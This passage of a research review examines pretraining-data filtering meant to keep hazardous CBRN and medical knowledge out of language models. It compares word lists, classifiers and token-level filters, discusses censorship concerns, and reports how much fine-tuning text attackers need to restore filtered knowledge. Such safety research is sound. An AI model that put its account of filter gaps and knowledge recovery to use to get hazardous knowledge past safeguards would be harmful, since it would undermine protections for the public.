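Replacing the list with a trained model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 model-based filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove web text in African American Language than text in White Mainstream English. Human readers judged that the C4 list had removed many texts that were unsuitable for training or that reinforced stereotypes, but they also considered 29% of the African American Language texts still in C4 inappropriate. The list often missed these because the writers had respelled a listed word or replaced some of its letters with asterisks. The readers agreed very little about what was inappropriate, so the exact percentage means little, but a list can clearly remove too much text and still miss text it should have removed.

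None of these audits concerned hazardous knowledge, and there is no obvious reason why a list of biological terms would penalise a dialect. The equivalent risk is that the list removes text by people who use these terms for good reasons, such as doctors who treat infections, vaccine researchers and patients. O'Brien and colleagues call their review of the removed documents modest, and they did not examine whose text was removed.

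### How much over-removal is acceptable?

If the list's precision on the web is 11%, it flags about eight harmless documents for every target. Removing everything it flags is worthwhile if leaving in one target would do more than eight times as much damage as losing one harmless document. For knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, many people would accept losing eight harmless documents per target, or far more.

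The calculation treats all harmless documents as equally valuable, but some are harder to replace than others. The web has thousands of reports on the oil price in 2021, so a model loses almost nothing if one is removed. A review of how the immune system rejects transplanted lungs is harder to replace, and a biological word list is much more likely to flag documents like it. The filtered models' scores on general exams fell only slightly, but these exams may not reveal the loss because few of their questions depend on specialist papers.

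Rathi and Radford give a reason to accept false positives. In their experiments, filtering with even a poor classifier could be highly effective if they lowered the classifier's threshold, trading precision for recall, and trained the model with enough computation. They also warn that removing whole documents to catch short passages wastes good text, which matters more when training text is scarce.

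Flagging harmless text by mistake may do more damage when a developer does more than delete it. Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with suppression, so a wrongly flagged document can be both removed from ordinary training and actively suppressed. They did not vary the quality of their classifier, so they did not measure how sensitive the method is to such mistakes.

### The censorship objection

Some critics worry more about deliberate misuse of filters than about mistaken removals. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety methods work equally well for censorship because they don't depend on the goal being good. The same keyword filtering that removes text about biology can remove text about a historical event. Filtering before training is expensive, so only governments and large companies could use it this way, but a model can't state a fact missing from its training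 data unless someone supplies it later.

Ball and Hackemann's main example comes from China. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building a collection of sensitive keywords, including words associated with subverting state power. Ball and Hackemann add that censorship of the public web can affect models even when their developers did not intend to censor them. They cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the available text.

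They also consider the objection that they are exaggerating, since a government that wants to control AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and courts in liberal democracies protect free expression. They reply that this protection depends on a state's willingness and ability to enforce the law, and that in the United States the constitution might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

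Developers of safety filters can reply that removing some harmless text is acceptable for the sake of high recall when the subject is weapons. This reasonably answers the complaint about lost text, but not the censorship objection, which is about who chooses the subject and whether anyone else can check. That objection would apply just as much to a filter that made no mistakes. A more precise filter would work better for censorship, because it could remove a forbidden subject without damaging the model in ways that users might notice.

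Ball and Hackemann do not want research on safety methods to stop. They want enough competing models for users to have a choice, and they ask developers to disclose their training data and methods, at least to independent auditors. The C4 audit was possible only because the word list was public and the researchers could recreate the corpus without applying it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers no longer release the details of their filters. Developers also have a safety reason to keep word lists on hazardous subjects secret, because a full list could point readers towards the knowledge it is meant to remove. Giving auditors confidential access would avoid that problem, provided the auditors were independent of both the developer and the government.

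## Do trained classifiers find hazardous documents better than word lists?

A classifier can use the words around a term, so it should raise fewer false alarms than a word list. The most detailed public test of this is Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built six detectors for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, then retrained models without the text that some of the detectors flagged. A small fine-tuned classifier was a useful filter, and adding a list of names to it brought no consistent gain. But they never trained a model with the list as its only filter, so their results don't show how much a classifier finds that a list would miss.

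### Six detectors

For the simplest detector, the researchers listed named entities (the names of particular things) connected with CBRN weapons and scored each document by how densely those names occurred in it. The *Deep Ignorance* rule instead flags any document with two or more listed terms, whatever its length. With a list of sailing terms, a 5,000-word travel diary that uses five of them once each has a density of 0.1%, and a 200-word forum post that uses one term once has a density of 0.5%. The *Deep Ignorance* rule would flag only the diary, while a density threshold of 0.3% would flag only the post.

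The second detector, fastText, is a very small classifier that learns from documents labelled harmful or harmless. It represents each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, by a set of numbers that it adjusts during training. To score a document, it averages these sets and converts the result into a probability. Before that last conversion, the score is simply an average of fixed contributions, one for each word or pair:

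Score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

If each contribution were a log ratio, fastText's score would be the average log ratio of the document's words, so fastText is the closest of the six detectors to keyness statistics. Unlike those statistics, fastText learns all the contributions together. If "halyard" and "jib" nearly always appear in the same documents, adding their log ratios counts much the same evidence twice, whereas training can adjust both contributions until the total fits the labels. Word pairs also provide a little context, enough to tell "violin bow" from "port bow".

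The third detector uses holdout loss. It counts a document as harmful if a "canary" model, specialised in harmful CBRN text, predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does. The researchers built one canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents, and another by putting such documents in the prompt of a model without the usual training to refuse requests.

The other three use a language model to judge the document. The prompted classifier is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, given a "constitution" that describes what counts as harmful. A second version uses a constitution focused on a different aspect of CBRN weapons. The fine-tuned classifier is a much smaller model that learned the distinction from labelled examples.

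### Scores on synthetic documents

The researchers had no labelled documents to test on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered questions from WMDP to produce the harmful ones.

| Detector | Runs on | F1 on synthetic documents | Role in the retraining experiments |
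|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | second step only |
| Fine-tuned classifier | a small language model | 0.94 | main filter |
| Prompted classifier, second version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | lower | none |
| Holdout loss | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | lower | none |
| fastText | word and word-pair vectors | lower | none |
| Named-entity matching | string lookup | not scored | addition to the main filter |

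Chen and colleagues give exact scores for the top two and show the others only on a chart. They did not measure precision or recall for named-entity matching, the only pure word list in the study, because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

Holdout loss ranked below the fine-tuned classifier even though it used a far larger model. This may be because holdout loss measures how closely a document resembles the harmful examples, while the classifier was also trained on harmless examples and could learn to tell the two apart. A keyness comparison with a general reference corpus would have the same weakness as holdout loss.

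The test documents were probably easier to classify than those in a real corpus. They were all answers to exam questions, and the harmless ones covered ordinary school and university science. The set had nothing like the pandemic news or specialist medical papers that word lists often flag by mistake. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage because versions of the same model wrote the text it was classifying.

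### Retraining with three filters

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier. They compared three filters:

- the fine-tuned classifier alone
- the fine-tuned classifier, with named-entity matching flagging documents in parallel
- the fine-tuned classifier, with the prompted classifier as a second step

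For each test they trained a pair of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. To measure what filtering had removed, they compared the two models' margins over the 25% that guessing would score on WMDP. With the fine-tuned classifier alone, at the threshold they chose, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%:

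Share of the margin kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed 2.9 percentage points, a third of the margin, which is the 33% reduction that the researchers report. They give each accuracy an error of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. They also tried several thresholds, and the 33% figure is for one of them, so it may be slightly too high by chance.

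At that threshold they found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose. When they filtered more aggressively, the losses were mainly in chemistry and biology, the fields closest to the subject being filtered out. They therefore judged the three filters by how much each reduced WMDP accuracy for a given loss in those two sciences.

Adding named-entity matching did not consistently improve this trade-off. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier had already caught most of the harmful documents that contained the names. That is plausible, since a document with many of these names should be easy for any classifier to catch. But the researchers used a narrow list that they compiled themselves, so the result is weak evidence about a list of several thousand terms like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

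Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter worse. Filtering then raised WMDP accuracy slightly instead of lowering it. The rise may be noise, but the lack of any fall is harder to dismiss, because filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone clearly lowered accuracy on the same exam.

This doesn't quite reverse the ranking of the two classifiers, because the prompted one never filtered a corpus by itself. But if the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, it must have cleared many of the documents that mattered. The prompted classifier would then have had poor recall on real text, which the synthetic documents had not revealed.

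The researchers offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, though a model can learn to recognise it from labelled examples. The mismatch was probably in form rather than subject. Few web pages or papers consist of a direct answer to an exam question, but the harmful test documents and the final exam both came from WMDP.

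An F1 difference of 0.02 was therefore a poor guide to which classifier would be more useful in a filter. Testing on labelled documents can still expose a bad detector, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two good ones unless the documents closely resemble the corpus. The researchers also looked through samples of flagged documents and found the kind of information they wanted to remove, but those samples couldn't show what the filter had missed.

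### No direct comparison with keyness statistics

No published study appears to have compared G², log ratio or a dispersion-based keyness measure with a trained classifier on hazardous text. The closest evidence comes from experiments that combined the two approaches or compared different kinds of classifier.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only to review what the word list had flagged, so it could not find anything the list had missed. Adding it made no clear difference to the exam scores. Its visible benefit was that it kept harmless text that the list had flagged.

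The two studies' results can't be compared directly. On the multiple-choice questions without known shortcuts, filtering with the *Deep Ignorance* word list cut the unfiltered model's margin over chance by about 42%, compared with 33% for Anthropic's classifier. But the models, corpora and questions were all different. A filter can also lower an exam score further simply by removing more text, and while the list removed about a twelfth of the documents, Chen and colleagues don't report how much text their classifier removed.

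The experiment log *Fasttext vs BERT* gives a cleaner comparison of classifiers on a harmless task, finding web text that resembles MMLU questions. It trained fastText and BERT, a small language model that reads words in context, on examples from the same sources. It then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the web documents that each classifier ranked highest.

The model trained on BERT's top 20% predicted test text best. On one test collection, its error was about 0.015 bits per byte lower than the fastText version's, a difference the authors consider significant. Context therefore helped, but this was a search for useful text, where missing a document does little harm. Models trained on either classifier's top 10% did worse than the one trained on BERT's top 20%, so the amount of text mattered as well as the choice of classifier.

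Because a classifier gives graded scores, a developer can also set different thresholds for different purposes. In their medical experiments, Glarou and Jaggi filtered out 20% of the corpus but used only the highest-scoring documents, which held 5% of the corpus's tokens, as the text to suppress. They point out that any medical document the classifier misses stays in ordinary pretraining, so the model learns from it what the rest of the method is meant to suppress. Rathi and Radford score individual tokens instead of whole documents.

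### What it costs to read the corpus

Named-entity matching used the least compute of Anthropic's six detectors. fastText used orders of magnitude less compute than the small fine-tuned model, which used much less than the detectors that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

By a standard rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two. Running a classifier over the whole corpus once would therefore add about a third to the computation needed for training if the classifier were as large as the model being trained, and about 0.3% if it were a hundredth of that size.

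By the same rule, if the ModernBERT classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, which has about 0.4 billion parameters, had read every document, it would have added roughly 2% to the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The word list removed the need to run the classifier on about nine in ten documents. This saving was worthwhile, but a large developer could probably do without it. The classifier's compute matters more when a developer searches a pool of text much larger than the one it trains on.

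A word list costs little, and anyone who has it can see exactly why it flagged a document. With a classifier, even the people who trained it may be unable to explain its score.

### What developers disclose

Commercial developers report using classifiers to filter training data, but give few details. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported using its Moderation API, a service that detects harmful content, along with safety classifiers to remove several kinds of data, including CBRN material. It added that most of its effective safety measures came after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context.

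In August 2025, OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters for its open-weight model gpt-oss, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper about the same model, reports that the company roughly halved several biology datasets. Halving a dataset reduces how often its facts appear in training, but will rarely remove a fact that many documents repeat.

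Other companies have been less specific. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) mentions "safety filtering" and quality filtering. Anthropic's entry for Claude Opus 4.7 lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods but does not explain what the classification was for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, and the only purpose it gives for filtering is to reduce personal information.

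The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes details about the removal of illegal content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It states that the measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones.

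Keyword rules are therefore still at least an option at OpenAI, one of the largest developers, but the summary doesn't confirm that the company used them for this model. Illegal content is also different from hazardous knowledge, since most of the biology in WMDP comes from scientific papers that anyone can legally read.

Vague wording is common in these summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 of them when enforcement began in August 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, because readers can't tell whether the company did. It found no relevant measures in the corresponding section of xAI's summary for its Grok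 model.

Meta says the safeguards for its Muse Spark model begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". The company explains that its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) does not list every safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, and concentrates on refusals and monitoring. In the report, Muse Spark scores 88.4% on the WMDP-Bio exam, close to the 88.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the 90.1% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

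Muse Spark could still answer most of the questions in WMDP, a test researchers use to judge filters like Meta's. Meta may have meant to remove only more dangerous text and keep the precursor knowledge that WMDP covers. Muse Spark also reasons at length before it answers, which may let it work out facts that weren't in its training text. Measuring the filter's effect would require comparing this score with that of an unfiltered version of the same model.

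## Can the search be narrowed from documents to spans?

The word lists and classifiers described so far mostly accept or reject whole documents. But a page about one subject can contain a useful passage about another, and a document filter can only remove that passage by removing the whole page.

GPT-2, a 2019 language model, picked up some French despite such a filter. Its developers at OpenAI had deliberately removed web pages that were not in English. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. Some English pages quoted a French phrase and translated it, as in a remark that "parfum" sounds somewhat better than "perfume".

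GPT-2's developers prompted it with a few example translations, then had it translate new sentences. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without translated sentence pairs scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution. It translated poorly, but better than its developers had expected after removing non-English pages from the training data.

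Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) tested the effect of such fragments by training models without them. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, they cut the training text of PaLM, a large Google model, into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and looked for pieces that contained a sentence together with its translation. These pieces made up about 0.5% of the text they used to train smaller models. When the researchers replaced the pieces with other bilingual text, a 1-billion-parameter model's average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

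Another 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on text that the detector classified as English, still scored 17.3. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of the small amounts of text in other languages that a detector misses, and of similarities between languages that share an alphabet.

Text on the same web page can also be unrelated. In a sample of 100 English and French pieces, 24 contained unrelated content in the two languages.

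Medical text is mixed with other text in much the same way. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, measured this in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Their token classifier found at least one medical token in 77% of all documents, so about 59% of documents contained some medical text but would have passed the document filter. The 59% figure is probably too high, since a classifier that makes occasional mistakes will find a medical token in almost any long page.

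### Labelling tokens without reading them

A token classifier needs labelled tokens to learn from, and labelling millions of them by hand is impractical. Rathi and Radford took their labels from inside another language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. As such a model reads, it represents each token by a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to one recognisable subject, such as references to health. The labelling had three steps:

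1. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another decided whether the description was medical. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, at least four standard deviations above their average.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted as medical if at least one of the features was active on it at all. The researchers repeated this step until no more tokens changed.

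The second step requires two features because some features are too broad. A general health feature might respond to ordinary biochemistry, which the model was supposed to keep.

The third step expands keywords into spans. In the phrase "insert the catheter", the second step might mark only "catheter". The third step can add "the" and then "insert" if a medical feature is at least slightly active on each. In a sentence about inserting a coin, "insert" would stay unmarked because there is no medical word near it.

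The labels are noisy, and Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results. Running Gemma over a whole pretraining corpus would also have taken too much compute. They therefore labelled a sample and used 8.2 million of its tokens to train a classifier that takes less compute to run, hoping it would learn the general pattern and ignore some of the noise.

### Reading in both directions

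A typical language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word reflects only the text up to that point. This makes classification harder when a word's meaning depends on what follows. In "the virus spread through the office network" and "the virus spread through the office staff", only the last word shows which kind of virus is meant.

Rathi and Radford trained two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined representations of each token. With 61 million parameters in each model, the pair reached an F1 of 0.880 on web text. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model that also reads in both directions, reached 0.812 with more than three times as many parameters as the pair. The final version used two models of 224 million parameters each, trained on extra medical papers, and reached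 0.894.

The document classifier, built on the same pair of models, had an F1 of 0.941, but this score isn't comparable with the token classifier's. The researchers scored the document classifier against a language model's classifications of whole documents, and the token classifier against labels from Gemma's features. Even a document classifier that classified every document correctly could discard a lot of harmless text, because half of the text in the flagged documents was not medical.

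By the usual rule of thumb, running the final pair over a corpus adds about 8% to the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but less than 0.2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

### Less biology lost for the same loss of medicine

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but keeps it from learning to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token with a marker, so the model neither sees the token nor learns to predict it. Removal leaves gaps in the text, while masking keeps it readable but may let the model learn something about medical words from their context.

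To compare token filtering with document filtering fairly, the researchers varied the thresholds so that each method removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset and measured its prediction error on medical and biology papers. For the same increase in error on medicine, token filtering consistently caused a smaller increase on biology than document filtering did. This is the best evidence in the study for filtering tokens, because it doesn't depend on one choice of threshold.

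The best-known result comes from larger models, which the researchers trained at sizes of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models using about 30 times less computation if the filtering removed whole documents, and more than 7,000 times less if it removed individual tokens.

These factors can be converted to model sizes, because the researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A factor of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A factor of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the factor of 7,000 apparently relies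 on extending the trend beyond the models they trained.

Prediction error also favours token filtering, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge for loss masking, because the filter directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens. They also used their labelling method to remove non-medical tokens from the test papers, so the test concentrated on the kind of token the filter targeted. Each classifier used its own best threshold here, so the two filters may not have removed the same amount of text. The factor of 7,000 is good evidence of a large effect on prediction, but it doesn't mean the model was 7,000 times worse at medicine.

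Tests of medical knowledge showed a smaller gap. Both kinds of filtering brought the largest models close to chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of these exams and on the medical subjects in MMLU. All the filtered models did about equally well on the subjects the researchers wanted to keep, though the token-filtered models scored slightly lower in biology than the unfiltered model.

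The researchers also had a language model judge answers to common health questions. They report in the text that token filtering made correct answers 10 times less frequent, but give a factor of up to 20 in a figure caption. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model replied that Covid is typically associated with temperatures below 0°C. The document-filtered model also confused a cold with cold weather, but mentioned coughing and a runny nose.

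At the largest model size, an attacker also needed nearly nine times as much medical text to restore the knowledge after token removal as after document filtering.

Token removal also made it easier to teach the model which questions to refuse. After training to decline medical questions and answer all others, the token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models learned to distinguish text they had trained on from text they had not. The token-filtered models were worse than the unfiltered model at telling one branch of medicine from another, so token removal would not help a developer who wanted different rules for different medical subjects.

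### Wrong labels, coarse labels and low thresholds

To measure the effect of mistakes, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their best classifier's labels at random, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when errors were few, but further increases made less difference as errors became more common. The best classifier disagreed with the labels from Gemma's features on 11% of tokens before any flipping, so a more accurate one might have made filtering considerably more effective.

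Flipping labels at random probably doesn't reproduce the mistakes a real classifier makes. Random flips let through scattered tokens from all topics, while a classifier that doesn't recognise a topic may miss every passage about it, leaving that part of the subject intact.

The researchers argue that a poor classifier with a low threshold can work if the model is large. The low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, but a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. Their experiment varied the threshold of their best classifier, so it did not test a poor one directly, and the lowest thresholds made the models worse at everything. In a separate comparison, they set several classifiers to flag exactly 20% of tokens, and the more accurate classifiers made better filters.

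A classifier trained on coarse labels was only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than one trained on token labels. To make the coarse labels, the researchers had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of its sentence or document. Models trained on text filtered by the coarse-label classifier had somewhat more medical ability, at the same level of general ability, than models trained on text filtered by the token-label classifier, and the gap grew with model size.

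A classifier can learn from such crude labels because the errors tend to cancel out. "The" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so its labels conflict, while the words of a diagnosis appear mostly in medical documents.

In a related test, a very small classifier labelled the training text for a larger one. The larger classifier became more accurate than the small one when both classified tokens, but less accurate when both classified whole documents. When good labels are scarce, errors in token labels may therefore do less harm than errors in document labels.

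### A second implementation

Glarou and Jaggi built their own version of token removal as a baseline for their suppression method, again with medicine as the subject to remove. They measured how much each filter increased a model's error on the correct answers to exam questions:

| Parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine | Token filter, biology |
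|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token filtering roughly doubled the damage to both medicine and biology. With either filter, the increase for medicine was about three to four times the increase for biology at every size. In this comparison, the token filter was stronger but not clearly more selective.

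The result doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the filters to do equal damage to medicine. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might have done more damage to biology. The document filter removed 20% of the corpus and the token filter hid 15%, or 20% for the largest model, so the token filter did more damage to medicine without removing more text. The document filter also had a very low threshold. On a test set, it caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not medical.

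Token filtering's advantage against fine-tuning was smaller than in the earlier study. At 1.03 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.2 times as much medical text to undo token filtering as to undo document filtering, compared with nearly nine times in Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models. Model size may explain some of the gap, since the ratio was only 1.3 in the smallest models Glarou and Jaggi trained.

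Training a small model against only the medical tokens in a document harmed its biology performance less than training it against the whole document, but the suppression was also easier to undo. The researchers suspect that errors in the token labels may be partly responsible.

*Mark, Don't Erase*, a 2026 paper on dual-use knowledge, keeps hazardous sentences in the text but labels them with a special marker during further training. It then teaches the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the marker is present. The method kept about 90% of the model's ability in neighbouring subjects and cut its accuracy on hazardous questions by more than 75%. It does not protect open-weight models, since the knowledge remains in the parameters. The paper also points out that different uses of a model require different boundaries between hazardous and harmless text, which is a problem whether filtering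 is done by document, sentence or span.

None of these experiments shows what token filtering would do to a very large model. Filtering became more effective as models grew in Rathi and Radford's tests, but removing text had less effect on the larger model in the translation experiment. The two trends are hard to compare because the studies removed different kinds of text and measured different abilities. Rathi and Radford warn that their own trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous capability from the few passages that a filter misses. Even a more precise classifier would miss influential tokens that contain no recognisable medical knowledge.

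### Scoring a word and locating a passage

A word has the same keyness score wherever it occurs, so a filter scores "sheet" the same in a new text about ropes as in one about beds. A token classifier instead scores each occurrence separately.

A word list can still show where its terms occur, but much of the useful information may be in the words around them. Suppose a 1,000-word travel article contains this sentence: "Lead the halyard down the mast, take three turns around the winch and pull." A list might include "halyard", "mast" and "winch". The other eleven words are too common to have high keyness, though they contain most of the instruction. Word counts over a whole corpus also can't show whether "turns" refers to sailing or driving in a particular sentence.

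Scoring whole documents doesn't work well for this article either. If the three sailing words each have a log ratio of 5.32 and all the others have 0, the average is 1.14 for the sentence but only 0.016 for the article. A filter that uses each document's average would almost certainly keep the article. A filter that deletes any document with two listed terms would remove all 1,000 words because of one 14-word sentence.

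Comparing two kinds of text doesn't require whole documents, however. In 2010, Moore and Lewis scored single sentences by comparing the predictions of two language models. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper, does something similar for each token. One reference model has learned harmful patterns, and the other has learned the task the developer wants. The difference between their errors on a token determines whether the model being fine-tuned learns from that token. Because both reference models use the context, a word like "sheet" can get a different score in every sentence. The method is for fine-tuning, where there is far less text to score than in pretraining.

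Rathi and Radford did not test a word list as a token filter, so their study doesn't measure how much worse it would be than a classifier. They did find that a classifier trained on document labels located medical passages almost as well as one trained on token labels. Keyness statistics also start from whole documents that someone has sorted into two groups. The classifier result suggests that such labels contain much of the information needed to find a passage, and that a word list would do worse because word counts discard the context a classifier uses.

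## Does removing text that mentions a fact remove the model's knowledge of it?

Developers who filter out training text about a subject expect the model to lack knowledge of it. The simplest way to test this is with a single fact. Researchers can search a corpus for the names in the fact, remove the matching text, train a model on the rest, and test it with a question that has one right answer.

Much of the older evidence is only correlational. Models answer questions about France better than questions about a small village, and the web has far more pages about France. The extra pages may be the reason, but facts that many people write about may also be easier to guess. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations with an intervention, in which they change only the documents and train the model again.

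The best-known correlation between how often training text mentions a fact and how well models recall it comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted co-occurrences, meaning documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 such documents in its training corpus, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

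Finding both names in a document is only a rough sign that the document states the fact. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, counts of the pair predicted accuracy better than counts of either name alone. For questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-name counts no longer predicted accuracy.

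Kandpal and colleagues also took a sample of questions, deleted the matching documents from the web corpus C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. On questions that originally had many matching documents, this model did much worse than one trained on all of C4. But the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the researchers trained the model for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. They compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but a weaker model would do somewhat worse on those too.

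### Repeating part of a model's training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes. They worked with OLMo 2, an open family of models whose developers released the training text, its order, and copies of the models saved at many points during training. This let them go back to a saved copy and repeat the next stretch of training with different documents:

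1. They chose facts that the model had just learned. It had answered them wrongly at every earlier saved copy, then correctly, and it still answered them correctly much later.
2. In the text that the model had read just before it learned these facts, they looked for documents that matched them.
3. They replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length, and trained the earlier copy on the changed text.

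Two training runs on identical text gave slightly different models, which the researchers attribute to how training divides the work among many chips. They therefore trained every version three or five times.

The facts were simple statements such as "The capital city of France is Paris", and the researchers tested them at two points in the training of a 1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model. They replaced the documents that mentioned both France and Paris, or the equivalent pair for another fact, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The models then learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer for that kind of question.

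At both points, replacing every document that mentioned either name prevented both models from learning the facts. This required changing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, which held 28% to 53% of the tokens. In both experiments, accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the models had not become worse at answering questions in general.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried the opposite, moving matching documents from a later stretch of training to an earlier one. The models then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. The particular pair of names mattered. When the researchers replaced documents about France and Paris with documents that expressed the same kind of relation without that pair, accuracy fell about as much as with random replacements.

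### Gender bias and exam questions

The researchers also applied this procedure to gender bias. In the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", a biased model may misidentify who "she" is because of the pronoun's gender. The researchers found professions for which the models showed such a bias, then switched the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. This reduced the bias in both models, for professions associated with men and for those associated with women. The switch affected 4.5% to 12.1% of documents but less than 1% of tokens.

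The researchers did not check whether the pronouns in these documents referred to the professions. Such crude matching may have been enough because the bias is itself an association between certain words. The tests used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Exam questions are harder to match, because many don't depend on a pair of names. For these, the researchers combined each question with its correct answer into a query and used two search methods. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses trained models to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how similar their lists are to the query's.

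For each question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents. They tested only questions that the model had just learned to answer, so the scores on the original text are high. The questions came from MMLU and two science question sets, OpenBookQA and SciQ. The baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer.

| Model and exam | Original text | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Baseline |
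|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

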